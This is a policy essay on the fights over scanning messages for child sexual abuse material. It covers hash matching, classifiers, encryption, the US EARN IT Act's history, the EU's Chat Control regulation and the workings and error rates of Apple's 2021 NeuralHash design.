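# Child-safety and privacy coalitions in the fights over message scanning, and what AI safety advocates can learn from them

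## How abuse material is found online, and why the two sides collide

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) means images and videos that show the sexual abuse of children. For more than fifteen years, large online services have searched what their users upload and send for CSAM and reported what they find to the authorities. Since 2019 this practice has been at the centre of a political dispute in the United States and Europe. Child-protection charities, survivor groups, police bodies and makers of detection software want it to continue, and some want to make it compulsory. Digital-rights groups, security researchers, lawyers and some technology companies oppose searches that cover everybody's private messages. The dispute intensified as messaging services adopted encryption that prevents even the companies from reading users' messages. The three main fights have been over the EARN IT Act in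 the US Congress, Apple's plan to scan photos on phones, and an EU regulation that its critics call "Chat Control".

### How a company catches a known image

The most reliable method, hash matching, finds copies of images that somebody has already confirmed as abuse. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) describes the process. A company chooses a hash function, a program that reduces a file to a short fingerprint (a "hash"). It gives the program to an organisation that may lawfully keep abuse images, such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States or the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) in Britain. That organisation runs the program over its collection and sends back only a list of the fingerprints. The company's servers then fingerprint every picture that users send and check it against the list. The hash function is usually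 "perceptual", meaning that a copy still matches after someone has resized or re-encoded it.

NCMEC's analysts look at a file at least three times before its hash goes on their list. By the end of 2025 they had shared more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*.

A match usually goes to a human moderator. If the moderator confirms it, US law requires the company to report it to the CyberTipline, the reporting centre that NCMEC has run since 1998, though the law does not require companies to search for such material. NCMEC adds what it knows, tries to work out where the user is, and passes the report to police there. *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (Levy and Robinson, 2022) describes what happens next in Britain. Levy and Robinson were both senior technical officials in British intelligence and cybersecurity, though they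 wrote in their own names. The National Crime Agency reviews every report it gets from NCMEC, and if a report contains enough information, police can apply for a warrant, make an arrest or step in to protect a child.

Hash matching rarely goes wrong. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), a review of scanning by messaging services, cites a test-based estimate of at most one false match in 50 billion for PhotoDNA, Microsoft's widely used hash function. It also reports that in 2024 Google's reviewers rejected 10 of the 1,834 items that the company's hash matching had flagged, or 0.54%. The two figures measure different things. PhotoDNA's is the chance that an innocent picture matches, while Google's is the share of matches that reviewers rejected.

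### New images and grooming

A list of known images can't be used to detect new images or grooming, in which an adult contacts a child in order to abuse the child and which may involve no images. For these, companies use classifiers, which are machine-learning models trained on labelled examples to estimate how likely a new image or conversation is to show abuse. Grooming tools score a chat on a series of characteristics and send it to a moderator if the overall score passes a threshold.

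The company sets that threshold. Raising it sends fewer innocent conversations to moderators but misses more grooming. Yubo, a social app popular with teenagers, reported that its moderators took no action on 13% of the cases its tools flagged as new abuse images or grooming in 2024, down from 20% the year before. This is one company's count, and the European Commission found that providers calculated their error rates in ways that are hard to compare. Still, a large gap between Yubo's figure and Google's is to be expected, because hash matching only has to establish that two files are the same, while a classifier has to estimate someone's age from a photograph or their intention from a few lines of chat. A family's beach photo or a teenager's joke can resemble abuse or grooming.

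Cruder tools make more mistakes. Abelson and colleagues cite Europol, the EU's police agency, which searches text for some 5,000 words connected with drugs and guns. On everybody's phone, the same list would presumably flag hunters, gun collectors and novelists. As a safeguard, EU law bars companies from reporting new material or suspected grooming until a person has confirmed it (European Parliament, *Temporary derogation from the ePrivacy directive*, 2026). Moderators must therefore also read the innocent conversations that are wrongly flagged, and the likely number of these across a whole continent became a central argument against the EU's proposal.

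### What encryption hides

All of this works only if the company can see the content. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipient's devices can unlock a message, so the company can't read it and matching on its servers stops working. The company still has metadata, the record of who contacted whom and when. Levy and Robinson give the example of a new account that contacts many accounts apparently belonging to children, most of which reject it. The account might belong to a groomer or a spammer. They doubt that police could do much with such a tip, because surveillance and arrest need stronger grounds than a suspicion unsupported by content.

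European figures show the effect. Reports to NCMEC about the EU from chat, messaging and email services fell from about 832,000 in 2023 to 344,000 in 2024, while reports from social media and gaming platforms rose from 352,000 to 394,000. NCMEC's chief executive, Michelle DeLaune, told a US Senate committee in March 2025 that encryption was part of the reason for the worldwide fall in reports, and the European Commission gave the same explanation for the European numbers.

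There are three places to check a message for abuse. The first is the company's server, but encryption prevents checking there. The second is the recipient, who can read the message and report it to the company. The third is the user's own device, where software can check a photo or text before the phone encrypts it or after the phone decrypts it. Engineers call this client-side scanning. The phone receives the list of hashes in an ordinary software update and checks for matches itself. A match alerts the company and eventually the police or, in some designs, a parent or the user. Apple's 2021 plan was the first concrete design.

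Client-side scanning leaves encryption intact in a narrow technical sense, as its supporters point out, but *When PETs misbehave* (2023; PETs are privacy-enhancing technologies) argues that this settles very little. The paper applies contextual integrity, a theory that judges a flow of information by whether it fits the expectations of the setting it came from. By that test, a scanner that notifies the police about the contents of a private chat intrudes on privacy, whether or not the message is encrypted in transit.

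### What the CyberTipline counts

The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, with 61.8 million images, videos and other files attached. Members of the public sent about 170,000 of the reports. Companies sent the rest, and five of them sent more than three quarters of the company reports.

Campaigners often quote these totals, which are easy to misread. A report is a notice that somebody found something suspicious, so the totals do not count children, offenders or new images. Of the files that companies submitted in 2025, 48% of the images and 28% of the videos were unique. Pictures of one child have turned up more than 1.4 million times over twenty years. Amazon's AI services sent more than 1.1 million reports about suspected material in AI training data, none of which contained usable information about a victim or an offender. NCMEC sorts reports into "referrals", which contain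 enough information for police to act on (18.8 million in 2025), and "informational" reports, which contain too little or concern viral images that many people have already reported (4.5 million). Those two numbers add up to more than the year's total, and NCMEC does not explain the difference.

The trend is also hard to interpret. The total number of reports fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024. The US campaign group Fight the New Drug notes that part of the fall came from a new feature that lets companies bundle reports of the same viral content. Reports of online enticement, however, rose by 158% in 2025, after the REPORT Act, a 2024 US law, made them compulsory.

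British figures give a better idea of what the reports lead to. Of the 29.4 million reports that NCMEC received in 2021, 102,842 reached the National Crime Agency, which passed 20,038 of them to local forces and its own teams. That year British police made more than 6,500 arrests or interviews under caution as a result of industry reports, and the authorities safeguarded more than 8,700 children. Levy and Robinson add that nobody can yet trace individual reports to convictions.

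The number of reports is itself a problem for the police. Pfefferkorn's *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* draws on interviews with 66 people, including police officers, prosecutors, defence lawyers and staff of NCMEC and the platforms. Two reports can look almost identical to an officer, yet one leads nowhere and the other leads to a child who is being abused at that moment.

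### The law on each side of the Atlantic

In the United States, the argument centers on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which shields online services from most liability for what their users post. A victim whose images circulate on a platform can generally sue the people who posted them but not the platform. Section 230 also blocks most state prosecutions of platforms over user posts, but it does not block federal criminal charges.

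In the European Union, by contrast, scanning private messages is unlawful without specific permission. The ePrivacy Directive protects the confidentiality of communications, and since December 2020 it has covered messaging apps and webmail. An interim regulation makes an exception for companies that choose to search for child abuse. The current version runs until 3 April 2028 and excludes end-to-end encrypted communications (anoni.net community, *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control*, 2026).

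The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the permanent law, the CSA Regulation, in May 2022. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can each amend the proposal, and both must accept the same text for it to become law. They usually negotiate that text in trilogues, closed talks that include the Commission. The Council votes by weighted majority, so a few large states can hold a proposal up.

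### Two coalitions

NCMEC is central to the child-safety coalition in the United States, as the clearing house and an advocate. The US Department of Justice supports the CyberTipline, and Meta helped develop the software NCMEC uses to share reports with police. Thorn, an American organisation, builds detection tools and offers them to platforms through Amazon's cloud marketplace, so it has a commercial interest in scanning as well as a cause. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), a campaign group that also opposes pornography and prostitution, focuses on liability. NCOSE's *219 Organizations, 64 Survivor Leaders Urge Congress to Pass EARN IT Act* (2023) announced a joint letter asking Congress to let victims sue platforms and states prosecute them.

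The European members talk more about permission to scan. The IWF says that matching known images works and protects privacy. Eurochild, a European network of children's organisations, has circulated an alliance's call for a permanent legal basis for voluntary detection of all forms of abuse, including grooming. Both positions appear in a digest of the EU talks by the anoni.net community (2026), *歐盟 Chat Control 協商裡的加密與自願掃描範圍*.

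In the United States, the civil-liberties coalition includes the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the American Civil Liberties Union, which both published critiques of Apple's plan within weeks of its announcement. Academic security researchers give the coalition much of its authority. *Bugs in our Pockets* has fourteen authors, including Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, who helped invent the cryptography that secure messaging depends on. In Germany, the campaign runs through groups such as Digitale Gesellschaft, the donation-funded news site netzpolitik.org, and Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament. The campaign was still gathering support in the last days of the EU negotiations, when *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026) publicised an open letter against indiscriminate scanning from nearly 600 security and privacy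 scientists. These groups want encryption left alone, and those that accept any scanning want it limited to suspects and approved by a judge.

The case for scanning starts from how rarely victims report abuse themselves. Of the 21.3 million reports in 2025, about 5,700 came directly from victims. Children whom an adult is grooming often do not know it, and offenders who trade images with each other have no reason to tell anyone. Reports also fall when companies stop looking. After EU privacy rules began to cover messaging in December 2020, reports about EU countries fell by about 58% until the first interim regulation took effect, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*, though nobody supposes that abuse fell by as much. Old images also harm the people in them each time they circulate, and hash matching can interrupt this without revealing anything about files that are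 not on the list of known images. Levy and Robinson found no reason why client-side scanning, which checks files on the user's device, could not be made safe in many of the situations that matter.

Opponents of scanning worry about what it could be used for once it exists. Abelson and colleagues call client-side scanning bulk interception, because it searches everybody's private files without a warrant or suspicion. Only policy limits the list of targeted material to abuse images, and a government could search for dissidents or gay content by changing little more than the list. A scanner on every phone also gives hackers, corrupt officials and controlling partners something new to exploit, while knowledgeable offenders can evade it. The results of scanning are also hard to measure. The European Commission could not link convictions to companies' reports, and judged its data insufficient to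 settle whether the interim law is proportionate. It still found "no indications" that the law is disproportionate, which Breyer, in *Chat control evaluation report*, calls an argument from ignorance. He has a point about the burden of proof, but the poor data do not show that scanning fails, and the British figures are evidence that reports lead to arrests and help keep children safe.

Both sides call child abuse a grave harm, and people on both sides worry about badly designed scanners. They disagree about means, scope and trust. On means, one proposal from Levy and Robinson looks like a compromise. A language model on the child's own phone would detect signs of grooming, warn the child and suggest a report, so no content would leave the phone unless the child sent it. Abelson and colleagues had already written that their objections hold no matter who receives the alert, because the scanner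 is on the phone either way. On scope, the two sides disagree about whether to search only for known images or also for new images and grooming, and whether to search everyone or only suspects.

Trust is the hardest of the three, because it concerns people who are not yet in office. Levy and Robinson propose that child-protection groups in several countries agree on a single list, with cryptographic proof that it contains only abuse images. That would make it hard to add other pictures secretly, but it would not stop a parliament from openly ordering a second list.

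## The EARN IT Act in the US Congress, 2019 to 2023

The lead sponsors of the EARN IT Act, Senators Lindsey Graham (a Republican from South Carolina) and Richard Blumenthal (a Democrat from Connecticut), wanted an exception to Section 230 that would let victims and state prosecutors take platforms to court over abuse material. They expected platforms to work harder against the material as a result. No version of the bill ordered companies to scan anything. Congress had made an exception to Section 230 only once before, in 2018, and that law influenced the whole debate.

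### FOSTA-SESTA

FOSTA-SESTA, the 2018 law named for the House and Senate bills behind it, let states prosecute platforms, and victims sue them, over sex trafficking by users. It also made it a federal crime to run a website in order to promote prostitution. The law gave anyone who wanted to narrow Section 230 further a template, which was to pick one kind of indefensible content and lift the immunity for that alone. By July 2020, EARN IT followed the template so closely that Pfefferkorn (2020), in *The EARN IT Act Threatens Our Online Freedoms*, called it "FOSTA redux".

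Opponents pointed to the law's results. In 2021 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the Justice Department had brought just one case under it. One person had sued for damages, and a court had dismissed the suit. *Opposition to the Eliminating Abusive and Rampant Neglect of Interactive Technologies Act* (2023), a letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee, contrasted this record with the harm it attributed to the law. It said that the law had driven sex workers offline and into danger, and that platforms had removed health and safety information and posts that had nothing to do with sex work.

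The audit is good evidence that prosecutors hardly used the law, though prosecutions would also be rare if the law had frightened platforms into compliance. The evidence of harm is thinner. The signatories relied on press interviews and on work by Hacking//Hustling, a sex workers' group. These sources describe what sex workers experienced, but they can't easily separate the law's effects from those of the FBI's seizure of Backpage, the main American site for sex advertisements, a few days before the president signed FOSTA-SESTA. The government could seize the site without the new law, which was awkward for the law's defenders. Supporters of EARN IT seem to have offered no figures showing that FOSTA-SESTA had reduced trafficking. They argued on principle that platforms should face liability because every other kind of business does.

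Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat and co-author of Section 230, became EARN IT's most persistent opponent in the Senate. He often compared the bill to SESTA/FOSTA, as did Fight for the Future's *The amended EARN IT Act magnifies the failures of SESTA/FOSTA* (2020). In July 2020, at an online event that Fight for the Future hosted, he warned that the bill would let any single state set the rules for internet content.

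### The draft and the bill of March 2020

*New York Times* reporting on abuse images in the autumn of 2019 helped inspire the bill, and a draft leaked in January 2020. In that draft, a 15-member commission would write "best practices" against child exploitation, and the Attorney General could rewrite them at will. Companies that did not follow the final practices would lose their immunity. In the bill that the sponsors introduced on 5 March, the Attorney General could no longer rewrite the practices but could still veto them, according to a post by Pfefferkorn for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) that compared the two versions.

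Under the March text, preserved in the U.S. Senate's *EARN IT Act of 2020* (2020), a commission of 19 chaired by the Attorney General would have 18 months to draft the practices. Two other agency heads would sit on it, and congressional leaders would appoint the remaining 16: four investigators and prosecutors, four survivors or people who work with victims, four employees of online services, two experts in constitutional law, consumer protection or privacy, and two computer scientists. A recommendation would need 14 votes. If the Attorney General approved it with the agreement of the other two agency heads, Congress would vote on the whole package under a fast-track procedure.

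A company would then keep its immunity if an officer certified that it followed the practices, and an officer who certified falsely would risk two years in prison. A company that did not certify would face state prosecutions and victims' lawsuits unless it persuaded a court that it had taken "reasonable measures" of its own. In the federal lawsuits, victims would only have to show that the company had been reckless, not that it knew about the material, as existing law required.

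The bill mentioned cryptography only once, among the qualifications for the commission's computer scientists, so opponents inferred the threat to encryption from the commission's instructions. The commission had to consider whether a product's design could make it "susceptible" to child exploitation, and how each practice would affect police investigations. William Barr, then Attorney General, regularly attacked end-to-end encryption as a cover for paedophiles. A commission under him could recommend that companies keep the ability to read messages. An encrypted messaging service would then have to weaken its encryption, or give up its immunity and defend its design in court against a charge of recklessness. Pfefferkorn noticed that the drafters had included a clause saying that nothing in the bill required companies to "search, screen, or scan", but had not included a similar clause for encryption.

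Some of this was guesswork about a commission that did not exist. Pfefferkorn objected that the 14-vote rule would let the majority ignore all four of the privacy, legal and computing experts. But six members could block a practice, so those four could have done so with only two of the company employees, and Congress still had to pass the package. The suspicion was still reasonable, and the government added to it. On the day the sponsors introduced the bill, Barr and officials from the other "Five Eyes" countries (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) announced 11 voluntary principles on child abuse, which six companies endorsed. The principles avoided mentioning encryption openly, but the officials spent most of the press conference discussing it.

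The sponsors replied that encryption was a distraction. At a hearing on 11 March reported by The Washington Times (2020), Blumenthal said it was possible that "Big Tech is using encryption as a subterfuge", and that encryption "can coexist with strong law enforcement". Dianne Feinstein, a California Democrat, was amazed that anyone would resist a bill to protect children, but neither reply addressed the missing clause.

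### The rewrite of July 2020

On 1 July, a day before the Judiciary Committee was due to vote, Graham and Blumenthal replaced the bill with a simpler one. Sen. Ron Wyden's office objected to the timing in *New Version of EARN IT Would Do Little to Stop CSAM*. The new bill kept the commission, but only in an advisory role. Every company would lose its Section 230 protection against victims' federal lawsuits over abuse material, and against state prosecutions and state civil claims over the "advertisement, promotion, presentation, distribution, or solicitation" of that material. Following the best practices would not restore the protection, so, as Pfefferkorn remarked, there was nothing left to "earn".

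The rewrite answered some serious objections by removing the Attorney General's veto and the legal force of the unelected commission's rules. But it also exposed companies to the laws of every state, and it set no minimum for what a company had to know to be liable. Federal criminal law punishes a company only if it knows that it is distributing abuse material. A state could require only recklessness, which means consciously ignoring a serious risk, or negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care. Florida already makes it a crime to transmit such material if a person "reasonably should have known" about it, and a national service would have to plan for the strictest state's law.

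Patrick Leahy, a Vermont Democrat, added the first clause to protect encryption. His amendment barred holding a company liable on the grounds that it offered end-to-end encryption, could not decrypt a message, or refused to do something that would undermine its ability to offer such encryption. The committee adopted the amendment and approved the bill 22 to 0, according to *Senate Judiciary Committee Approves EARN IT Act* (2020) by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC). EPIC was unusual among privacy groups in supporting both strong encryption and reform of Section 230.

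Leahy's clause was the strongest protection for encryption in any version of the bill, but the word "because" weakened it. A plaintiff could blame a company for something other than encryption, and the company would have to prove in court that encryption was the real issue. Article 19's *Opposition to the Eliminating Abusive and Rampant Neglect of Interactive Technologies Act* (2020), a September letter from a coalition of 26 groups, gave client-side scanning as an example. The clause would protect a company that refused to install a scanner on users' phones only if a court agreed that the scanner undermined end-to-end encryption. Supporters of client-side scanning say it doesn't, and the company could be held liable if a judge agreed with them.

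Leahy's clause also gave companies a reason to encrypt more and scan less, which the sponsors can't have wanted. Companies that could not see their users' content would be safer in court. Graham had meanwhile introduced a separate bill, the Lawful Access to Encrypted Data Act, which would have required companies to be able to decrypt data for the police, so his support for the clause reassured few people who worried about encryption.

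### The bills of 2022 and 2023

When the sponsors reintroduced the bill in February 2022, they replaced Leahy's clause, which had barred liability for encryption outright, with wording from a House version of autumn 2020. The new clause provided only that encryption could not "serve as an independent basis for liability", and the next paragraph let courts consider it as evidence. The bill of April 2023 kept both provisions.

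Suppose a state lets victims sue anyone who negligently distributes abuse images. A man sends such images through an encrypted app, whose owner can't see them. A victim sues the owner, arguing that a careful company would not have chosen a design that kept it from noticing abuse. Because the claim is based on negligence, the clause doesn't block it, and the jury may treat the decision to encrypt as proof of negligence. *How the US EARN IT Act Threatens Security, Confidentiality, and Safety Online* (Campbell, Morris and colleagues, 2022) adds that the clause, read literally, does nothing. Offering encryption is not an existing offence, so it could never have been an independent basis for liability.

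They go too far in concluding that companies would have to build a backdoor, scan messages outside the encryption, or stop offering encryption. A company could also keep its encryption and fight the lawsuits, and Meta or Apple could afford to. The signatories of the 2023 letter had a better point about small services, which a single lawsuit could bankrupt.

The sponsors did not dispute that the bill would let states use standards other than knowledge. ACLU (2023) cites a video of the February 2022 committee meeting in which Blumenthal acknowledged that this was part of the bill's purpose. In 2023 he called the bill a "narrow, targeted carve-out". It applied only to abuse material, but it covered every kind of online intermediary, including internet providers and the networks that deliver other companies' web pages, whose job has never been to judge the content they carry. In May 2023 Dick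 Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the committee, offered a further amendment. Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, thanked him but said that the bill still lacked a clear definition of recklessness.

### The Fourth Amendment argument

Opponents also argued that EARN IT would help offenders escape conviction. The reasoning has four steps:

1. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government. It doesn't bind private companies, so when Google chooses to scan its own servers and reports what it finds, prosecutors can use the results.
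2. A private company can become the government's agent. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989) the Supreme Court applied the Amendment to drug tests that private railways carried out under federal rules. In *United States v. Stevenson* (2013) a federal appeals court wrote that it also applies if a law "so strongly encourages" a private search that the search is not "primarily the result of private initiative".
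3. Agents of the government normally need a warrant, and for that they need grounds to suspect a particular person. A scan of everybody's files has neither.
4. Courts normally exclude evidence from an unlawful search, and a prosecution for possessing images is hard to win without the images.

The present system depends on companies searching for abuse material for their own reasons. NetChoice (2023), a trade association of technology companies, told the committee that providers look for this material because they don't want it on their services, and that this "independent motivation" keeps the evidence admissible. Courts could exclude the evidence if they found that companies were searching on the government's behalf, and a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Ackerman* (2016) that NCMEC, formally a private charity, counts as part of the government.

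The argument fitted the March 2020 bill best, because that bill offered companies immunity, which they could hardly do without, in return for following practices that the Attorney General had approved. The July rewrite removed that offer, and Pfefferkorn conceded that the question had become "a closer call". From then on the argument rested mainly on state law. The groups that signed the later letters cited obscenity laws in Illinois and South Carolina that punish people who fail to "exercise reasonable inspection" of what they distribute. Section 230 shields platforms from such laws. If EARN IT removed that protection, a defendant could argue that the state had compelled the scan that caught him.

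The cases that opponents cited help them less than the quotations suggest. The government won *Stevenson* because AOL had chosen to scan its users' emails, and the duty to report what it found did not make it a government agent. In *Skinner*, the Court went on to uphold the drug tests without warrants because they served railway safety. That reasoning wouldn't justify scans meant to produce prosecutions, but it does show that a private company can act for the government and still search lawfully. The risk of a lawsuit is also not the same as an order to search. Many businesses inspect their premises for fear of being sued without becoming agents of the police.

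Guilty defendants would not necessarily go free either. Under *Illinois v. Krull* (1987), courts can admit evidence that police gathered in good faith under a law that judges later strike down. Ackerman lost because the investigators had acted in good faith. Prosecutions would be at serious risk once a court had ruled against compelled scanning, since nobody could then claim good faith. EARN IT also may not have covered the Illinois and South Carolina laws, which deal with obscenity in general. And the National District Attorneys Association, whose members would have dealt with the lost cases, supported the bill.

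The argument is strong against an outright duty to scan, plausible against the March 2020 bill, and speculative against the later versions. It explains why the sponsors repeatedly chose liability over a simpler order to scan.

### The coalitions

Opposition to the bill grew each time it was introduced. The day after its first introduction in March 2020, New America's Open Technology Institute announced a letter from 25 groups (*Civil Society Coalition Condemns EARN IT Act for Failing to Protect Children*, 2020). In February 2022, the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group in Washington, led another letter. Access Now (2022), which signed it, reported "over 60" signatories, but the copy in Article 19's *Opposition to the Eliminating Abusive and Rampant Neglect of Interactive Technologies Act* (2022) lists 51. By May 2023, Common Dreams counted 133 opposing groups.

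The growth came largely from outside the digital-rights world. The first letter dealt with encryption, the Constitution and money for the police. By 2023 the signatories included GLAAD, the Transgender Law Center, the American Library Association and eight local chapters of Indivisible, a progressive grassroots network. LGBTQ groups feared that nervous platforms would delete anything that looked sexual, as they said platforms already did with their members' posts. Encryption had also become a practical concern for people who had never lobbied on it. The Supreme Court had ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, and the letter now cited police who had used private Facebook messages in an abortion prosecution.

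The bill's supporters outnumbered its opponents. Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office claimed in *Blackburn & Colleagues' EARN IT Act Closer to Becoming Law* (2022) that more than 250 "groups, survivors and stakeholders" supported it, including NCMEC. In May 2023, 219 organisations and 64 survivor leaders signed a letter organised by NCOSE. They answered the privacy argument by arguing that victims whose images circulate online have already lost their privacy, and that a right to sue might restore some of it. They also claimed that some of the biggest companies ignored their legal duty to report.

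The number of organisations on each side matters less than who they were, since a neighbourhood group and a national one each count once. The supporters' letter had organisations from all 50 states, which helps when lobbying senators, while the opponents' list of 133 included groups from Uganda, Mexico, Portugal and Canada. Survivors also had more standing in the debate than any civil-liberties lawyer, and Graham cited their letters in committee.

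Both coalitions crossed the usual political lines. Americans for Prosperity, a conservative free-market group that the Koch brothers founded, announced its opposition jointly with the American Civil Liberties Union in March 2020 and again in May 2023. FreedomWorks, also conservative, signed the first coalition letter alongside the progressive group Demand Progress. The groups openly gave different reasons for opposing the bill and needed to agree only on a "no" vote. In the 2023 joint statement, published as Americans for Prosperity (2023), the conservative group's analyst warned of a threat to "individual freedom", while the ACLU's lawyer listed abortion seekers and union organisers among the people who rely on encryption. The statement also claimed that the bill would let the Attorney General judge whether platforms' efforts were adequate, which fits the March 2020 bill better than the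 2023 Senate bill.

The bill's supporters included the National Organization for Women and NCOSE, an anti-pornography group. Josh Hawley, a conservative Republican from Missouri, sponsored it alongside Feinstein. Because both supporters and opponents came from the left and the right, the parties never took opposing positions on the bill, which helped it through committee but did little to advance it afterwards.

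### Three approvals and no floor vote

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill three times without recording a vote against it. The vote was 22 to 0 in 2020. The committee then used voice votes, which do not record names, on 10 February 2022 and 4 May 2023, according to its *Results of Executive Business Meeting* (2022 and 2023). Most of its members were sponsors, with the committee's agenda listing 12 of 22 in 2022 and 13 of 21 in 2023.

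Several committee members had doubts about the bill despite the unanimous votes. Next TV's *Senate Judiciary Panel Approves EARN It Act* reported that in 2022 the members advanced it on the understanding that they would work on some issues before a floor vote. Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, put the opponents' letter into the record. A year later, according to Communications Daily's *Unanimous Senate Judiciary Passes Earn It Act for Third Time* (2023), Lee objected to the recklessness standard. Alex Padilla of California feared that minorities' lawful speech would be censored, and Ossoff and Cory Booker of New Jersey worried about encryption. All of them let the bill pass. Few senators want to vote against a bill to protect children, and a committee vote does not commit them to supporting the final text. The objections also differed, so an amendment that satisfied Lee would not have satisfied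 Booker.

Outside the committee, these doubts mattered more. The majority leader decides which bills the Senate debates, and a contested bill can take up days and needs 60 votes to end the debate. The 2022 bill had 22 co-sponsors. A bill can also pass without debate by unanimous consent, if no senator objects. Graham and Blumenthal tried this in the summer of 2020, and Techdirt's *Senators Graham And Blumenthal Can't Even 'Earn' The EARN IT Act* (2020) described them as sneaking the bill past the Senate. On 3 August Wyden announced in the Congressional Record (2020) that he would object. The opponents had not won a single vote in committee, but one senator's objection was enough to block unanimous consent. Wyden also offered an alternative to EARN IT, a bill to spend more than $5 billion on investigators, prosecutors and others who work against child exploitation, so that senators could oppose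 EARN IT and still act on the problem. The coalition letter of September 2020 asked every senator to object as he had.

Wyden could close the shortcut, but he couldn't stop a majority leader who was willing to spend the time. Neither Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader in 2020, nor Chuck Schumer, the Democrat who followed him, brought the bill to the floor. Graham blamed the technology companies. Minutes before the committee's third approval he predicted that the bill would "go nowhere", and Blumenthal warned of an "army of lobbyists". NetChoice and other industry groups did lobby against it, and Axios' *Committee punts kids online safety bills* (2023) reports a lobbyist's view that the text needed more work before it could pass the Senate. But senators with no obvious wish to please the industry had the same reservations, and the record doesn't show that lobbying decided the matter. No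 House committee ever voted on the bill.

The sponsors' priorities had also begun to differ. In February 2024 Graham sought unanimous consent for the Judiciary Committee's child-safety bills, including EARN IT. Blumenthal told Communications Daily, in *Graham Pushing Unanimous Consent for Judiciary's Kids' Online Safety Bills* (2024), that he would back any method that worked, but he was asking Schumer for floor time for a different bill, the Kids Online Safety Act. When senators asked for unanimous consent that March, Wyden blocked them, as Techdirt's *Ron Wyden Had To Stop Bad "Protect The Children" Internet Bills* reported with approval. EARN IT had been on the Senate's calendar since 15 May 2023 and was still there when that Congress ended in January 2025.

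## Apple's plan to scan photos on phones, 2021 to 2022, and its aftermath

On 5 August 2021, after the first EARN IT bill had lapsed and before the second was introduced, Apple announced that it would start looking for known abuse images among its customers' photos, though no law required it to. Apple had long reported far fewer such images than other big technology companies. In 2020 it sent 265 reports to the CyberTipline, while Facebook sent more than 20 million. Other companies scanned pictures on their own servers, and Apple could have done the same, since it held the encryption keys to iCloud Photos, its online photo storage service. Instead, it decided to have the phone do part of the matching.

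Apple defended scanning photos on phones on privacy grounds. Its *Expanded Protections for Children Frequently Asked Questions* (2021) called scanning on a company's servers a privacy risk for all users, and promised that under the new system Apple would learn nothing about a customer's pictures unless they included a collection of known abuse images.

Apple announced two other changes on the same day, which muddled the argument from the start. The Messages app would warn children before they viewed or sent a naked picture, and Siri would discourage searches for abuse material. New America's *A Technical Explainer on Apple's Concerning Privacy Changes* (2021) therefore begins by separating the three changes.

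### How the system would have worked

The fullest description is a security review that Apple (2021) published about a week after the announcement. Matching would have gone through five steps:

1. As a photo sets off for iCloud Photos, the phone computes a fingerprint called a NeuralHash. A neural network turns the picture into a list of numbers, and the software reduces those to 96 bits. The Eclectic Light Company's *How Apple intends checking images for CSAM* (2021) describes the training. Engineers show the network pairs of images, some of them one picture before and after editing and others two different pictures, until it sorts both kinds correctly. A cropped or black-and-white copy should then have the same NeuralHash as the original. Apple had not trained the network on abuse images, so it could not recognise abuse in a new picture.
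2. The phone also carries a list of the NeuralHashes of known abuse images. Apple collects hashes from child-safety organisations and keeps only those that organisations under two different governments have both supplied. It encrypts ("blinds") the list with a secret that stays on its servers and ships it inside the operating system. The phone can calculate with the list, but its owner can't read it.
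3. The phone finds the place on the list where the photo's hash would be and uses the blinded entry there to lock a small package, the "safety voucher". The voucher contains the NeuralHash and a low-resolution copy of the photo. Apple's server receives it along with the photo and can open this lock only if the photo's hash and the entry match. The phone never finds out whether they did.
4. A second lock needs a key that belongs to the whole account, and each voucher carries only one share of it. The method, threshold secret sharing, resembles drawing a curve through points. Two points fix a straight line, but one point leaves every slope possible, and a more complicated curve needs more points. Apple expected to set the threshold at 30 matches, so 29 would reveal nothing. The phone also sends some dummy vouchers, which stop Apple from counting the matches of anyone below the threshold.
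5. Above the threshold, the server can open the matching vouchers and no others. A second, secret hash function checks the low-resolution copies, and then an Apple employee looks at them. If they show abuse, Apple closes the account and reports the customer to NCMEC. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) adds that customers could appeal.

Apple planned to launch the system in the United States, in an update to iOS 15. It would have scanned only photos being uploaded to iCloud Photos, so an offender could have avoided it by turning that service off.

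### The odds of an innocent account reaching 30

Apple tested NeuralHash by comparing 100 million ordinary photographs with NCMEC's list and found three false matches. It found none among about 500,000 pornographic pictures of adults. When it set the threshold, it assumed a much higher rate of one false match per million photos.

If each photo has a one-in-a-million chance of a false match, a customer with 10,000 photos can expect 0.01 false matches, which means about a 1 in 100 chance of getting any. If errors are also independent, so that a false match on one photo doesn't change the chance of one on another, the chance of at least k false matches is very close to 0.01ᵏ divided by k!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. That is about 1 in 20,000 for two matches, 1 in 1.2 trillion for five, and 4 × 10⁻⁹³, or effectively zero, for 30.

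Apple's stated target was less than one chance in a trillion per year of wrongly flagging a given account, and a threshold of five matches would have met it for this customer. The company chose 30 because it based its calculation on a photo library larger than any customer had. By the same formula, which overstates the risk for very large libraries, a threshold of 30 meets the target for up to about 4.8 million photos. At one in a trillion, there would be about one false alarm every 670 years among Apple's 1.5 billion users.

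The safety margin also left Apple room to lower the threshold. Apple reserved the right to do so as it learned more about its error rate, promising only to stay within the one-in-a-trillion target. If it had come to trust its measured rate of three in 100 million, it could have lowered the threshold to about nine and still met that target, even for a library of 4.8 million photos.

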